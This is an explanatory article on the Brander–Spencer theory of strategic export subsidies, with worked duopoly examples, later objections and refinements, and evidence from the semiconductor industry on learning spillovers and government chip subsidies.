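# The Brander–Spencer model of export subsidies and its use in AI and chip policy

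## How can subsidising an exporter make a country richer?

The Brander–Spencer model, named after the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer, is a theory about export subsidies, which are payments a government makes to a firm for each unit it sells abroad. Their 1985 paper, *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed that an export subsidy can add more to a country's income than it costs taxpayers if the exporter has only a few foreign rivals and they respond by selling less. The extra income comes out of the rivals' profits. According to Spencer's university page, a 2000 retrospective listed the paper as the most cited in the *Journal of International Economics* since the journal began in 1971. The reasoning is relevant to any industry with only a few sellers worldwide, which is why it comes up in arguments about chips and AI.

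Economists class the model as one of strategic trade policy, which means subsidies, taxes or trade barriers that a government uses to change how a few large firms compete across borders. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *strategic trade policy*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, point out that "strategic" refers to firms that must take account of one another's decisions, not to military aims or an industry's importance. Industrial policy is a broader category that covers government action meant to change which industries a country has.

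### Why export subsidies usually lose money

Until the 1980s, most trade theory assumed perfect competition, in which there are so many sellers that none can influence the price. Under that assumption, an export subsidy benefits foreign customers at the exporting country's expense. Suppose a product costs 10 to make and competition keeps its price at 10. If the government pays exporters 2 a unit, competition drives the export price down to 8. The country then uses 10 worth of labour and materials to make something it sells abroad for 8, so it loses 2 on every unit it exports.

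Macmillan's textbook chapter on export subsidies counts a loss even for a small country, which cannot move the world price. The subsidy draws resources into the wrong production and distorts what people at home consume. A large country loses more. Macmillan's *Export Subsidies in a Large Home Country* explains that its extra exports push down the world price of its own product, so it earns less on everything it was already selling, while the importing country gains.

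All of this assumes there is no profit to win. Under perfect competition, the price equals the cost of making the last unit, and long-run profits are zero. In an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, or a duopoly, a market with two, the price can stay above that cost. Firms can then earn rent, which is profit above what their capital and labour would earn in their next best use. If an extra export costs 10 to make and sells for 50, the country that makes it gains 40. If a policy can move some of those sales from a foreign firm to a home firm, it also moves the rent, which economists call profit shifting.

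### The model and the best subsidy

Brander and Spencer's model has one home firm and one foreign firm, which make identical goods. High fixed costs or some other barrier keep new firms out. In the simplest version, both firms sell everything in a third country. This assumption is convenient because, with no customers at home, the home country's gain is its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

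Events run in two stages. The home government first commits itself to a subsidy of *s* per unit. Both firms see it, and then they choose their outputs at the same time, each taking the other's output as given. This is quantity competition, or Cournot competition, after the French economist who described it in 1838. (The main alternative is price competition, or Bertrand competition, in which each firm sets a price and takes its rival's price as given.)

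Write x for the home firm's exports, y for the foreign firm's, and p(x + y) for the price at which customers will buy the two together. If the home firm's costs are c(x), its profit is

xp(x + y) − c(x) + sx.

The firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to profit. That happens when

p + xp' − c' + s = 0.

Here p' is the change in price when total output rises by one unit, which is negative, and c' is the cost of making one more unit. The firm weighs the price and subsidy it would collect on an extra unit against the cost of making it and the revenue it would lose from the lower price on its other units.

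Suppose the price is 130 − x − y, where x is the home firm's output and y is the foreign firm's, and each unit costs either firm 10 to make. With a subsidy of s per unit, the home firm's most profitable output is (120 + s − y)/2, and the foreign firm's is (120 − x)/2. These formulas are the firms' reaction functions, which give each firm's most profitable output for any output its rival chooses. The market settles where both hold at once. Without a subsidy, each firm makes 40 units, the price is 50, and each firm's profit is 40 × 40 = 1,600.

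With a subsidy, solving the same two equations gives x = 40 + 2s/3 and y = 40 − s/3. Each extra dollar of subsidy per unit raises home output by two thirds of a unit and lowers foreign output by one third. The foreign firm produces less because the home firm's larger output lowers the price, which makes the foreign firm's last few units unprofitable. Economists call the two outputs strategic substitutes, meaning that more output from one firm makes extra output less profitable for the other. This holds whenever demand is a straight line, as here, and for many curved demands too.

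Now take the government's side. National welfare is the firm's profit less the subsidy bill, or

xp(x + y) − c(x).

The subsidy has dropped out, since taxpayers lose exactly what the firm receives. Only its effect on the two outputs remains. Let x_s and y_s stand for the change in each firm's output per unit of subsidy. When s rises a little, welfare changes by

(p + xp' − c')x_s + xp'y_s.

From the firm's own condition above, the bracket equals −s. Welfare therefore changes by −sx_s + xp'y_s, and the best subsidy is the one at which this is zero:

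s = xp'(y_s/x_s).

Both p' and y_s are negative and x_s is positive, so the best subsidy is positive. The expression also shows why a small subsidy makes the country richer. At s = 0 the first term is zero, because the firm has already chosen its most profitable output and a slight change in it barely affects profit. The remaining term is the gain from the rival cutting its output. In the example, a subsidy of 1 per unit costs taxpayers about 41 and raises the firm's profit by about 54.

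In the example, p' is −1 and y_s/x_s is −1/2, so the best subsidy per unit equals half of home output, which comes to 30. The home firm sells 60 units, the foreign firm sells 30, and the price falls to 40. The home firm's profit rises to 3,600, of which 1,800 is subsidy, so the country's net gain is 1,800, up from 1,600 without the subsidy. Foreign profit falls from 1,600 to 900.

The old objection to export subsidies still applies, because the home country does sell more cheaply. It loses 10 on each of the 40 units it was already selling, or 400 in total. But it also sells 20 more units, each earning 30 above its cost, or 600 in total, which leaves a net gain of 200. Under perfect competition, the extra units would earn nothing above their cost, so only the loss of 400 would remain.

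Customers in the third country gain more than either exporting country. Their surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 3,200 to 4,050. They gain 850, partly by paying less for what they already bought and partly by buying more. The foreign firm loses 700 but the home country gains only 200, so the term "profit shifting" slightly overstates the home country's benefit. That benefit is also unevenly distributed, since shareholders gain 2,000 and taxpayers pay 1,800.

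Brander (1995) pointed out in *Strategic Trade Policy*, a survey of the field, that with straight-line demand, the best subsidy is larger the lower the home firm's costs are relative to its rival's. If the home firm's unit cost in the example were 30 instead of 10, the best subsidy would fall from 30 to 20. A government following this logic would go against political habit by backing its strongest exporters rather than the firms most in need of help.

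### Why the firm cannot do it alone

If the home firm would earn more by selling 60 units, even before counting the subsidy, why does it sell only 40 without the subsidy? It has the same information as the government and a stronger interest in its own profit.

Suppose the home firm announces an output of 60, hoping that the foreign firm will respond with 30. The foreign firm would not believe the announcement. If it did make 30, the home firm's best output without a subsidy would be 45, which would earn 2,025 instead of the 1,800 it would earn by making 60. The foreign firm therefore ignores the announcement and makes 40. If the home firm made 60 anyway, the price would fall to 30 and the home firm's profit to 1,200.

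A subsidy of 30 removes the temptation, because the subsidised firm's best output is now 60 when the foreign firm makes 30. The foreign firm now only has to see that the subsidised firm's costs have changed, rather than trust a promise.

The outcome is the same as if the firm were a Stackelberg leader, which commits to its output first, knowing how its rival will respond. In this market, a leader would produce 60 and earn 1,800 without a subsidy, and its rival would produce 30. Leahy and Neary (2010), in *Oligopoly and Trade*, describe the policy as the government passing its first-mover advantage to the firm.

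The gain therefore depends entirely on the foreign firm cutting its output in response to the subsidy. If the home government paid 30 in secret, the foreign firm would still make 40, the home firm would make 55, and national income would fall to 1,375 because the extra output would lower the price. A promised subsidy that the foreign firm doubted would be no better, because the firm would have no reason to cut its output.

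The 1985 article mostly assumes that a government can commit to a policy when a firm cannot. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) gives two reasons. Governments change tax and subsidy rates slowly, so a rate that is in place tends to stay there. They also set so many rates that a reputation for keeping to announced policies is worth protecting. Both reasons seem plausible for a subsidy written into law, but they are weaker for one that a minister can withdraw at short notice.

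Commitment had been the weak point in Brander and Spencer's earliest work on the subject. *Tariffs and the Extraction of Foreign Monopoly Rents under Potential Entry* (Brander and Spencer 1980, published in a journal in 1981) studied a foreign monopolist that sells enough in the home market to keep a local competitor from starting up. A tariff can then take some of the monopolist's rent without raising the price, because the monopolist has to keep selling the same amount to keep the competitor out. Spencer and Brander conceded in 2008 that the threat to keep sales high was empty, because once a competitor had entered, the monopolist would do better to cut its sales and make room. In the 1983 paper, firms and governments move in an order that rules out empty threats, but the main instrument is a research subsidy. The 1985 paper kept that order and dropped the research, leaving only exports.

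### When both governments subsidise

So far the foreign government has not responded to its firm's loss of 700. If it can subsidise too, each government's best subsidy is 30 minus a quarter of the other's. Both governments are choosing their best subsidy only when each pays 24.

Each firm then sells 48 units at a price of 34, and each country earns 48 × 24 = 1,152 after paying for its subsidy, less than the 1,600 it earned without subsidies. The table compares the possibilities. National income means the firm's profit minus any subsidy, or plus any tax the government collects from it.

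| Policy | Home output | Foreign output | Price | Home income | Foreign income | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 40 | 40 | 50 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Home alone subsidises at 30 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 1,800 | 900 | 4,050 |
| Home alone subsidises at 24 | 56 | 32 | 42 | 1,792 | 1,024 | 3,872 |
| Both subsidise at 24 | 48 | 48 | 34 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 4,608 |
| Both tax exports at 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

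Each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does. If the other abstains, a subsidy of 24 raises a country's income from 1,600 to 1,792. If the other subsidises, the same subsidy raises it from 1,024 to 1,152. Both therefore subsidise, and each ends up with 1,152 instead of the 1,600 it would have had if neither had subsidised. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Brander and Spencer concluded that a country that gives up its subsidy cannot expect the other to follow, and will do worse than if it had kept subsidising.

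The two exporting countries could earn even more than under free trade if both taxed exports. Without subsidies or taxes, their firms compete with each other and together sell more than a monopolist would. If both governments charged a tax of 30 a unit, each firm would cut back to 30 units and the price would rise to 70. Each country would then earn 1,800, counting the tax revenue, which is half of what a monopolist would earn. But each government acting alone would prefer to subsidise exports.

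Such a pact would be hard to maintain. If one government kept its export tax of 30 while the other switched to its own best policy, a subsidy of 37.5, the second country's income would rise to about 2,813 and the first's would fall to about 281. Brander and Spencer assumed that exporting countries cannot make binding agreements of this kind.

The third country can also capture part of the exporting firms' rent, by putting a tariff on their goods. *Trade Warfare* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) shows when this makes the country better off. Usually the firms lower their pre-tariff price, so the price customers pay rises by less than the tariff, and the revenue is worth more than the customers lose. In the example, with no export subsidies, the importing country's best tariff is 30. It raises the price customers pay by only 20, from 50 to 70, and the country's total gain from the trade rises from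 3,200 to 3,600.

If all three governments act at once, and demand is straight-line and costs are equal, the importing country sets a tariff equal to the sum of the two export subsidies, according to the 1985 article. In the example, each exporting government pays about 17 a unit and the importing government charges about 34. The importing government collects about 30 per cent more tariff revenue than it would without the subsidies, so part of the exporters' public money ends up in its treasury. Each exporting country is left with about 588, compared with 900 with a tariff but no subsidies. The tariff discourages subsidies somewhat, because each exporting government lowers its subsidy by a fifth of any tariff increase, but both governments still have a reason to subsidise.

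This gives international subsidy rules a purpose that they lack under perfect competition, where an export subsidy hurts the country that pays it and a government needs no treaty to make it stop. In an oligopoly, a government that stops subsidising gives up a gain, so it will want the other side to stop as well, which is how trade negotiators tend to talk. Spencer and Brander made this point in 2008. The rules are nonetheless a bargain among exporters. In the example, the total gain to everyone, including buyers and net of subsidy costs, is 6,912 in the subsidy war and 6,400 under free trade, because even at 34 the price is well above the cost of 10 and the extra units are worth making. Buyers gain 1,408 from the war, so they have no reason to want it stopped.

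Brander and Spencer warned that public money may cost the economy more than its face value and that firms may waste effort lobbying for it, and they did not present their model as a recommendation to subsidise. They also discussed the trade rules of 1985, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and reasoned that exporting countries have as much reason to cheat on a subsidy ban as to agree to one, so the ban would need "regular reinforcement" to survive. GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, bans export subsidies and, as eCampusOntario's open textbook notes, has a process for settling disputes about them. Importing governments may also punish a breach with countervailing duties, which are import taxes that offset the foreign subsidy and raise revenue.

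## When does the model call for a tax, or for no policy at all?

The case for an export subsidy depends on the foreign firm selling less in response. In *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy Under Oligopoly*, Eaton and Grossman (1983) kept Brander and Spencer's two firms and third-country market but let the firms compete in other ways. They found that the best policy may be a subsidy, a tax or neither, depending on how the home firm expects its rival to respond.

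### What the home firm expects of its rival

When the home firm considers selling one more unit, it expects its rival's output to change by some amount e. The actual change is g. Both are usually zero or negative, since one firm's extra sales tend to displace the other's. Eaton and Grossman's theorem is that an export tax raises national income if g is greater than e, and a subsidy raises it if g is less than e. If the two are equal, the government should neither tax nor subsidize exports.

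To see why, let p_x and p_y be the changes in the home firm's price when home output and foreign output rise by one unit. A firm that expects e and receives a subsidy of s per unit expands until

p + x(p_x + p_y e) − c' + s = 0.

The country's gain from one more unit leaves out the subsidy and depends on what the rival actually does:

p + x(p_x + p_y g) − c'.

Using the firm's condition, this gain equals xp_y(g − e) − s. It reaches zero, and the country has nothing more to win, when

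s = xp_y(g − e).

Because p_y is negative, s is positive (a subsidy) when g is less than e and negative (a tax) when g is greater than e.

Under quantity competition, each firm takes its rival's output as given, so e is zero. In the earlier quantity example, the rival actually cuts its output by half a unit for each extra home unit, which gives s = 60 × (−1) × (−1/2) = 30, the same subsidy as before. In Eaton and Grossman's terms, the home firm is too pessimistic. It sells too little because it doesn't expect its rival to cut output in response.

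Under price competition, the home firm assumes its rival's price won't change, so it expects a price cut to win many of the rival's customers. Usually the rival cuts its price too and keeps more of them than the home firm expected. The home firm therefore sells too much, and a tax corrects this. In the abstract of the version published in 1986, Eaton and Grossman write that a subsidy is "often" right under quantity competition and a tax is "generally" best under price competition. The exceptions come from unusual demand or cost curves.

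If the firm's expectation is correct, the government has no error to exploit. Eaton and Grossman cite an argument by the economist Timothy Bresnahan that firms will learn their rivals' true responses if market conditions change often enough. But the idea of a mistaken expectation is awkward in a model where both firms choose once and at the same time, because neither can respond to the other. Brander noted in 1995 that economists had largely dropped this interpretation for that reason, though they still use e to measure how hard firms compete. If e is read that way, the theorem implies that the government does best with no export policy at some degree of rivalry between quantity and price competition.

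### A price example

Suppose production costs nothing and each firm sells 168 − 2p + P units, where p is its own price and P is its rival's. The products are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each firm's most profitable price is (168 + P)/4. Both therefore charge 56, sell 112 units and earn 6,272.

If the home government taxes exports at 7.5 a unit, the home firm raises its price to 60, the foreign firm raises its price by less, to 57, and home sales fall to 105. Home income, including the tax revenue, rises to 60 × 105 = 6,300, the most that any tax or subsidy can achieve here. A subsidy of the same size lowers both prices and cuts home income to 6,188.

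| Policy | Home price | Foreign price | Home income | Foreign income | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56 | 6,272 | 6,272 | 0 |
| Home tax of 7.5 | 60 | 57 | 6,300 | 6,498 | −547 |
| Home subsidy of 7.5 | 52 | 55 | 6,188 | 6,050 | +573 |
| Both tax at about 7.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 6,531 | 6,531 | −1,114 |

The theorem gives the same tax. If the home firm lowers its price by 1 and its rival does not react, home sales rise by 2 and foreign sales fall by 1, so e = −1/2. But the rival reacts by lowering its own price by 0.25. Home sales then rise by only 1.75 and foreign sales fall by only 0.5, so g = −2/7. An extra foreign unit lowers the home firm's price by 1/3, so with home sales of 105 the formula gives s = −7.5.

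The tax works because both firms would earn more if both charged more, but neither can trust the other to do so. If the home firm promised to charge 60 and the foreign firm believed it and charged 57, the home firm would earn more by breaking its promise and charging 56.25. The tax makes 60 the home firm's best price, so the foreign firm can safely raise its own. Buyers lose 547, more than the 254 that the two exporting countries gain together.

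The export tax would be an odd policy to defend in public, because the foreign country gains 226 and the home country only 28. The home firm's after-tax profit falls to about 5,513, so its owners come out ahead only if the government returns the roughly 788 in revenue in a way that does not depend on sales. If the foreign government also taxes its exports, both exporting countries gain even more, whereas a subsidy war under quantity competition makes both poorer.

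A government that mistakes price competition for quantity competition will therefore subsidise exports when it should tax them. In the example, the subsidy loses 84, three times the 28 that the tax would have gained. The ratio is the same in the quantity example, where a subsidy of 30 gains 200 and a tax of 30 loses 600, and it holds whenever demand is linear and unit costs are constant. If a government thinks the best policy is either a subsidy or a tax of the same size, and the right choice would gain the same amount in either case, it should be more than 75 per cent sure which is right before it acts at full strength.

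Two papers help predict whether firms will compete on quantity or on price. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, showed that firms that first decide how much to produce and then compete on price can reach the same outcome as firms that compete on quantity. Neary and Tharakan (2005), in *Endogenous Mode of Competition in General Equilibrium*, found that an industry behaves as if firms competed on quantity when the benefits of investing in capacity are large enough, and as if they competed on price when those benefits are small. The subsidy argument is therefore more plausible for goods made in large plants that are slow to build than for goods whose makers can quickly meet any order.

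The kind of competition may itself change when policy changes. Choi, Lee and Lim (2016), in *Strategic Trade Policies in International Rivalry When Competition Mode Is Endogenous*, let firms choose between competing on price and on quantity under a subsidy policy. Each firm chose price, although both would have earned more by competing on quantity. Under trade liberalisation, they switched to quantity.

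### More home firms, and dearer public money

Even when firms compete on quantity, the subsidy can fail if the country has several exporters, because each takes sales from the others as well as from foreign firms.

Let there be n home firms and m foreign firms with equal, constant unit costs, and let the price fall by 1 for each extra unit sold. Write k for the price minus the unit cost. Each foreign firm then sells k units and each subsidised home firm sells k + s. If A is the value of k when nothing is sold, adding up everyone's sales gives

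k = (A − ns)/(n + m + 1).

National income is nk(k + s). When s rises slightly from zero, income changes by

nk(m + 1 − n)/(n + m + 1)

per unit of subsidy. This is positive only if n is less than m + 1. With one foreign rival, a subsidy therefore helps a country that has one exporter, does nothing for a country with two, and hurts a country with three.

In the quantity example, two home firms facing one foreign firm sell 30 units each without any help, for a total of 60, which a single home firm reached only with a subsidy. Three home firms sell 72 units and earn the country 1,728. An export tax of 10 raises those earnings to 1,800 by reducing competition among the home firms. Eaton and Grossman found that this reason for a tax remains even when every firm's expectations are correct.

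The cost of public money, which Brander and Spencer warned about, also weakens the case for a subsidy. Each dollar raised costs the economy more than a dollar because taxes discourage work and investment. Brander took a range of $1.17 to $1.56 for this cost from 1985 work by Charles Ballard and colleagues.

If a dollar of public funds costs d dollars, national income in the quantity example is

(40 + 2s/3)(40 − s/3) − (d − 1)s(40 + 2s/3).

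Starting from s = 0, a small subsidy changes national welfare by 40/3 − 40(d − 1) per unit of subsidy, which is positive only if d is below 4/3. Larger subsidies do worse per dollar than the first small one, so no subsidy pays once a dollar of public funds costs 1.33 dollars or more. This threshold is near the middle of Brander's range.

Even with the cost of funds at 1.17, the bottom of the range, the best subsidy drops from 30 to just under 10 and the gain from 200 to about 32. A government that ignored this cost and still paid 30 would end up with 1,494, less than the 1,600 it would have had without a subsidy.

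Foreign ownership weakens the case for a subsidy in the same way, because foreign shareholders' share of the profit leaves the country while home taxpayers cover the whole subsidy. In the example, no subsidy benefits the home country once foreigners own a quarter of the home firm.

### Home buyers and scarce scientists

The third-country assumption leaves out buyers at home. In an oligopoly, these buyers pay more than the good costs to make and buy too little, so a policy that lowers the price has a second benefit. If the subsidy covers everything the firm makes and the price is the same everywhere, Brander and Spencer's 1985 formula gains a term for home consumption. In the quantity example, the best subsidy becomes half of home output plus half of home consumption.

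A subsidy paid only on exports is less certain to help home buyers than a production subsidy, since it gives the firm a reason to send goods abroad. An export tax keeps more goods at home. Eaton and Grossman could not say in general whether an export subsidy or an export tax is better once home buyers' interests are counted. Home consumption therefore strengthens the case for subsidising production more clearly than the case for subsidising exports.

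Analyzing one industry at a time also misses the harm a subsidy can do to other domestic industries. In work from 1986 described in Brander's survey, Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman considered several oligopolies that all draw on a country's fixed supply of scientists. A subsidy that expands one industry draws scientists away from the others, which then lose profit to their own foreign rivals.

Suppose the country has a second industry identical to the one in the quantity example, and just enough scientists for each to make 40 units. Together the two industries earn 3,200. If a subsidy raises one industry's output to 50 units, the other's falls to 30, and their combined income falls to 3,100. Subsidising both equally doesn't change output, and, as Leahy and Neary point out, the money goes to the scientists as higher pay.

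A government could still gain by favouring the industries where an extra scientist brings in the most profit from abroad, but it would need to compare industries rather than just find one with high profits. The objection is also weaker if other workers can do part of the scientists' jobs or if scientists can move between countries. Brander cites a study by David Ulph and Alan Winters in which research subsidies were worthwhile because they attracted scientists from abroad.

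### What happens when new firms can enter

The gains described so far assume that high profits do not attract new firms. If entry continues until every firm just covers its costs, there is no rent left to shift. Brander considered this an extreme case. Entry can stop while existing firms still earn a good profit, because one more firm would make a loss. Firms with lower costs can also stay profitable even when the last firm to enter makes no profit.

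Etro (2011), in *Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy*, argued that when firms can freely enter the foreign market, an export subsidy is the best policy under both price and quantity competition. An export tax no longer works under price competition, because the higher prices it causes attract new firms until the extra profit is gone. A subsidy lets the home firm expand while some foreign firms leave. If goods are identical, firms compete on quantity, and unit costs eventually rise with output, then the best subsidy is the price divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent).

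Suppose that, in a version of the quantity example, each firm must spend 900 to enter the market. Without a subsidy, one home firm and two foreign firms sell 30 units each at a price of 40, and each just recovers its 900. A subsidy of 30 raises home sales to 60, and one foreign firm stays out. Total sales and the price do not change, but the home country now earns 900 after paying for the subsidy, up from nothing. This gain comes from the 900 that the missing firm no longer spends on entering, since the foreign firms had no profit to lose.

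This reply to Eaton and Grossman is strong because it removes the need to know how firms compete. But if both foreign firms have already spent their 900 and stay in the market, the same subsidy earns the country about 281 instead of 900.

The result also requires a fixed number of home firms, as in Etro's model. If any new home firm could claim the subsidy of 30, four home firms would enter, the price would fall to the unit cost of 10, and the country would lose 3,600, the entire subsidy bill. The result therefore applies to an industry that new firms can enter abroad but not at home, which is unusual unless the government decides who may receive the subsidy.

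### Subsidising research or capacity instead

Another reply keeps the number of firms fixed but has the government subsidize research instead of exports. In Spencer and Brander's 1983 model, firms choose their research spending first and their outputs afterwards, and research lowers the cost of production. A research subsidy leads the home firm to do more research and the foreign firm to do less, and the best subsidy equals the profit the home firm gains from its rival's cutback. Spencer and Brander remarked that the same reasoning applies to investment in capital, and that price competition would not change the nature of their results as long as the products differed slightly.

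The case for research subsidies is more robust because the home firm already allows for the effect of its research on later prices or outputs, but needs the government's help to discourage its rival's research. With linear demand, a firm's profit grows with the square of its margin, so cutting costs is worth less to a firm with a thin margin. When one firm's unit cost falls by 1, its rival's margin shrinks by 1/3 in the quantity example and by 2/15 in the price example. In both cases, the rival has less reason to do research.

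Later work broadly supports this. Leahy and Neary's general condition for an investment subsidy to be the best policy is that a rival's investment either raises both the home firm's profit and its incentive to invest, or lowers both. They expect this to hold for most simple forms of demand and cost. *Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition* (Maggi, 1996) studies firms that choose capacity and then price. As capacity limits become more important, the outcome moves from price competition to quantity competition. A capacity subsidy can raise home income across the whole range.

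These results answer Eaton and Grossman's objection, but not the objections about the cost of public funds and the limited supply of scientists. In a 1994 paper covered in Brander's survey, Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger found that the case for a research subsidy holds under both price and quantity competition if research lowers expected costs without changing how uncertain they are. But a tax on research may be better if research also changes that uncertainty, or if several home firms are competing with one another.

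The best policy also depends on which instruments governments can use. If they were free to subsidise exports, then in Spencer and Brander's model they should also tax research, because firms trying to intimidate their rivals spend more on it than they need to. Research subsidies are the best policy in that model only because trade rules limit export subsidies.

Subsidising research instead of exports does not end the problem of subsidy wars either. Leahy and Neary found that when little know-how leaks between firms and competition is intense, governments acting separately subsidise investment too much, and the exporting countries would be better off with no subsidies. They also found that these governments subsidise too little when enough know-how leaks for one firm's research to help its rivals.

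### What the government knows, and who tells it

To set any of these policies well, a government needs to know the firms' costs, the demand they face and how they compete, all of which the firms know better than it does. The best export subsidy is larger for a firm with lower costs, so a firm has a reason to understate its costs. In the quantity example, a firm with a unit cost of 30 would raise its subsidy from 20 to 30 by convincing the government that its cost was 10.

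A government that doesn't know a firm's costs can sometimes infer them by offering several combinations of lump sums and per-unit payments and seeing which one the firm chooses. Larry Qiu, whose work Brander's survey describes, found that such a menu is better when firms compete on quantity and a single uniform programme is better when they compete on price, so the government still has to know how firms compete.

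Firms can also take advantage of a government that sets its subsidy after they set their prices. Brander describes a 1987 model by Carmichael, prompted by testimony from a former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank that exporters such as Boeing set their prices before the bank decided on its support. In the model, the firm raises its price because it knows the government will then offset the increase for foreign buyers. Once prices are set, paying the subsidy is the government's best option, but the country would lose nothing by abolishing the programme.

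The quantity example also shows how costly the lobbying that Brander and Spencer warned about could be. A subsidy of 30 is worth 2,000 to the firm's shareholders but only 200 to the country. The firm would be willing to spend far more than 200 on lobbyists, lawyers and consultants to get it, and if the time they put in is worth more than 200, the country is worse off than if nobody had proposed the subsidy.

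## What does the chip industry show about subsidies and export controls?

Chipmaking has a few large sellers, as Brander and Spencer's model requires. A chipmaker's unit cost also falls as its accumulated output grows, an effect called learning-by-doing that their 1985 model leaves out. Up to 90 per cent of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and experience can bring that below 10 per cent. A policy that shifts sales from one firm to another can therefore also give the second firm a cost advantage later.

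### Japan's protected memory market

Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, simulated the market for 16K random access memory (RAM) chips from 1978 to 1983. These were the first chips that Japan exported on a large scale. US firms complained that Japan's electronics companies bought from one another and kept imports out. Baldwin and Krugman asked whether Japan could have exported the chips without that protected home market.

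In their model, each firm chooses its capacity K at the start and keeps it. Output grows over time t because the share of working chips rises with the number of batches the firm has made. Output at any moment is K^(1+θ) × t^θ, where θ is about 0.39, so a firm with twice the capacity makes about 2.6 times as many chips. Protected home sales encourage a firm to build more capacity, which lowers its unit cost and helps it export.

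Baldwin and Krugman took the learning rate, the response of demand to price and transport costs from other studies. They chose the model's other values so that six identical US firms and three identical Japanese firms, all earning zero profit, reproduced the actual prices and market shares. US firms sold less in Japan than the model predicted for an open market. Baldwin and Krugman attributed the gap to a hidden barrier equivalent to a tariff of about 26 per cent. They then ran the model without the barrier, and again with each country charging a 100 per cent tariff.

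| Policy | US firms | Japanese firms | US price ($) | Japanese price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan protected, as in 1978–83 | 6 | 3 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Free trade | 7 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| Trade war | 7 | 5 | 1.49 | 2.19 |

Under free trade, no Japanese firm enters. Without protected sales, a Japanese firm would have higher costs, which would lose it more sales and raise its costs further. Japan still gains about 6 per cent more from this market than it does with protection, counting buyers' surplus and profits, and the US gains about 11 per cent more. Protection made Japan an exporter, but entry competed away the rent its firms could have earned from exports, so nothing offset the higher price that Japanese buyers paid. The trade war leaves both countries worse off, partly because smaller firms learn less.

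The weak point is the assumption about how firms compete. To explain how nine firms survived, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that a US firm selling one more unit at home expected total sales to rise by almost four units, rather than by one as in ordinary quantity competition. With ordinary quantity competition and their learning rate, a single market would have room for only about two firms. They called these parameters "not too plausible" and suspected that they had overstated the advantage of size. Learning might depend partly on time rather than output, or firms might accept losses on memory chips to gain skills they could use elsewhere. The 26 per cent tariff figure is also uncertain, because it is based on the assumption that US firms would have competed in Japan exactly as they did at home.

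### How much chipmakers learn from one another

Baldwin and Krugman assumed that firms kept what they learned from production to themselves. If that knowledge spreads abroad, a subsidy also helps the foreign firms it is supposed to displace.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured these leaks, or spillovers, in seven generations of memory chips. They had quarterly shipment data from 32 firms for 1974–92 but no cost data, so they assumed that firms compete on quantity and inferred costs from prices and market shares. They counted a firm's experience as its own accumulated output plus separate fractions of its domestic and foreign rivals' output.

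Costs fell by about 20 per cent each time experience doubled. On average, a firm learned 0.28 times as much from a chip made by a domestic rival as from one it made itself, and 0.32 times as much from a foreign rival's chip, so know-how crossed borders as easily as it moved between firms in the same country. But rivals together made so many more chips that a firm gained more experience from their production than from its own. Irwin and Klenow concluded that a country subsidising its chipmakers partly provides "an international public good", although some of the apparent leakage may be know-how that firms trade through joint ventures or by hiring one another's engineers.

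They also found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others, and that experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. The second finding weakens the argument that a temporary subsidy can win a lasting lead, but the evidence is mixed. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another kind of memory chip and found widespread learning across generations. Gruber agreed that firms learn mainly from their own production and that it matters little whether the rivals they learn from are domestic or foreign.

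*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies chips other than memory. It uses 17,089 survey responses from 2004–2019, in which chip designers without factories reported what they paid foundries, the companies that make chips to order. The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so the paper treats each country as one producer.

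Goldberg and colleagues estimated that a foundry's costs fall by 22.3 per cent when its experience doubles. A chip made abroad adds about 0.14 as much to that experience as one the foundry makes itself, though the 95 per cent range is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.25. Foreign output is still large enough that its total effect probably exceeds that of the foundry's own output. When they left out learning from abroad, the estimated fall in costs dropped to 12.4 per cent.

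The evidence for these spillovers comes largely from countries that start making a type of chip late. These latecomers start at lower prices than the pioneers, Taiwan and Japan, did, which suggests that they have learned from the pioneers' experience. The low prices could also be explained by a government covering its firms' early losses. Goldberg and colleagues could not rule this out for China, but they found the same pattern in other latecomers.

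The estimated learning rate barely changes, to 22.9 per cent, when foundries are assumed to compete on price instead of quantity. This makes the estimate more credible, but it also means the study cannot show which kind of competition prevails. In Eaton and Grossman's analysis, the choice between a subsidy and a tax depends on whether firms compete on price or quantity.

Extending the first section's example shows how spillovers weaken profit shifting. Suppose the foreign firm learned enough from each extra unit the home firm produced to lower its own unit cost by 1. That saving would offset the fall in price, so the foreign firm would have no reason to cut output, and the best subsidy would be zero. If the spillover were half as large, the best subsidy would fall from 30 to about 12, and the country's gain would fall from 200 to about 33.

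### What governments spend, and why

Goldberg and colleagues also searched an international database of trade policies for government support to chipmakers between 2010 and 2022. They found 58 measures in 17 countries, most of them subsidies, with a marked increase after 2020. The largest included South Korea's $72 billion package of 2021, the $47 billion that China put into its "Big Fund" for chip investment, and $39 billion under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

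China spent by far the most in total, but South Korea spent more relative to its GDP. For every $1,000 of average annual GDP, South Korea committed $51 over the whole period and China committed $42. Both figures are rough. The 2021 package accounts for nearly all of South Korea's total, and China's total depends on an outside estimate of provincial spending. Goldberg and colleagues did not know how that estimate was made. They also counted loans and share purchases at full value, although a government may get that money back.

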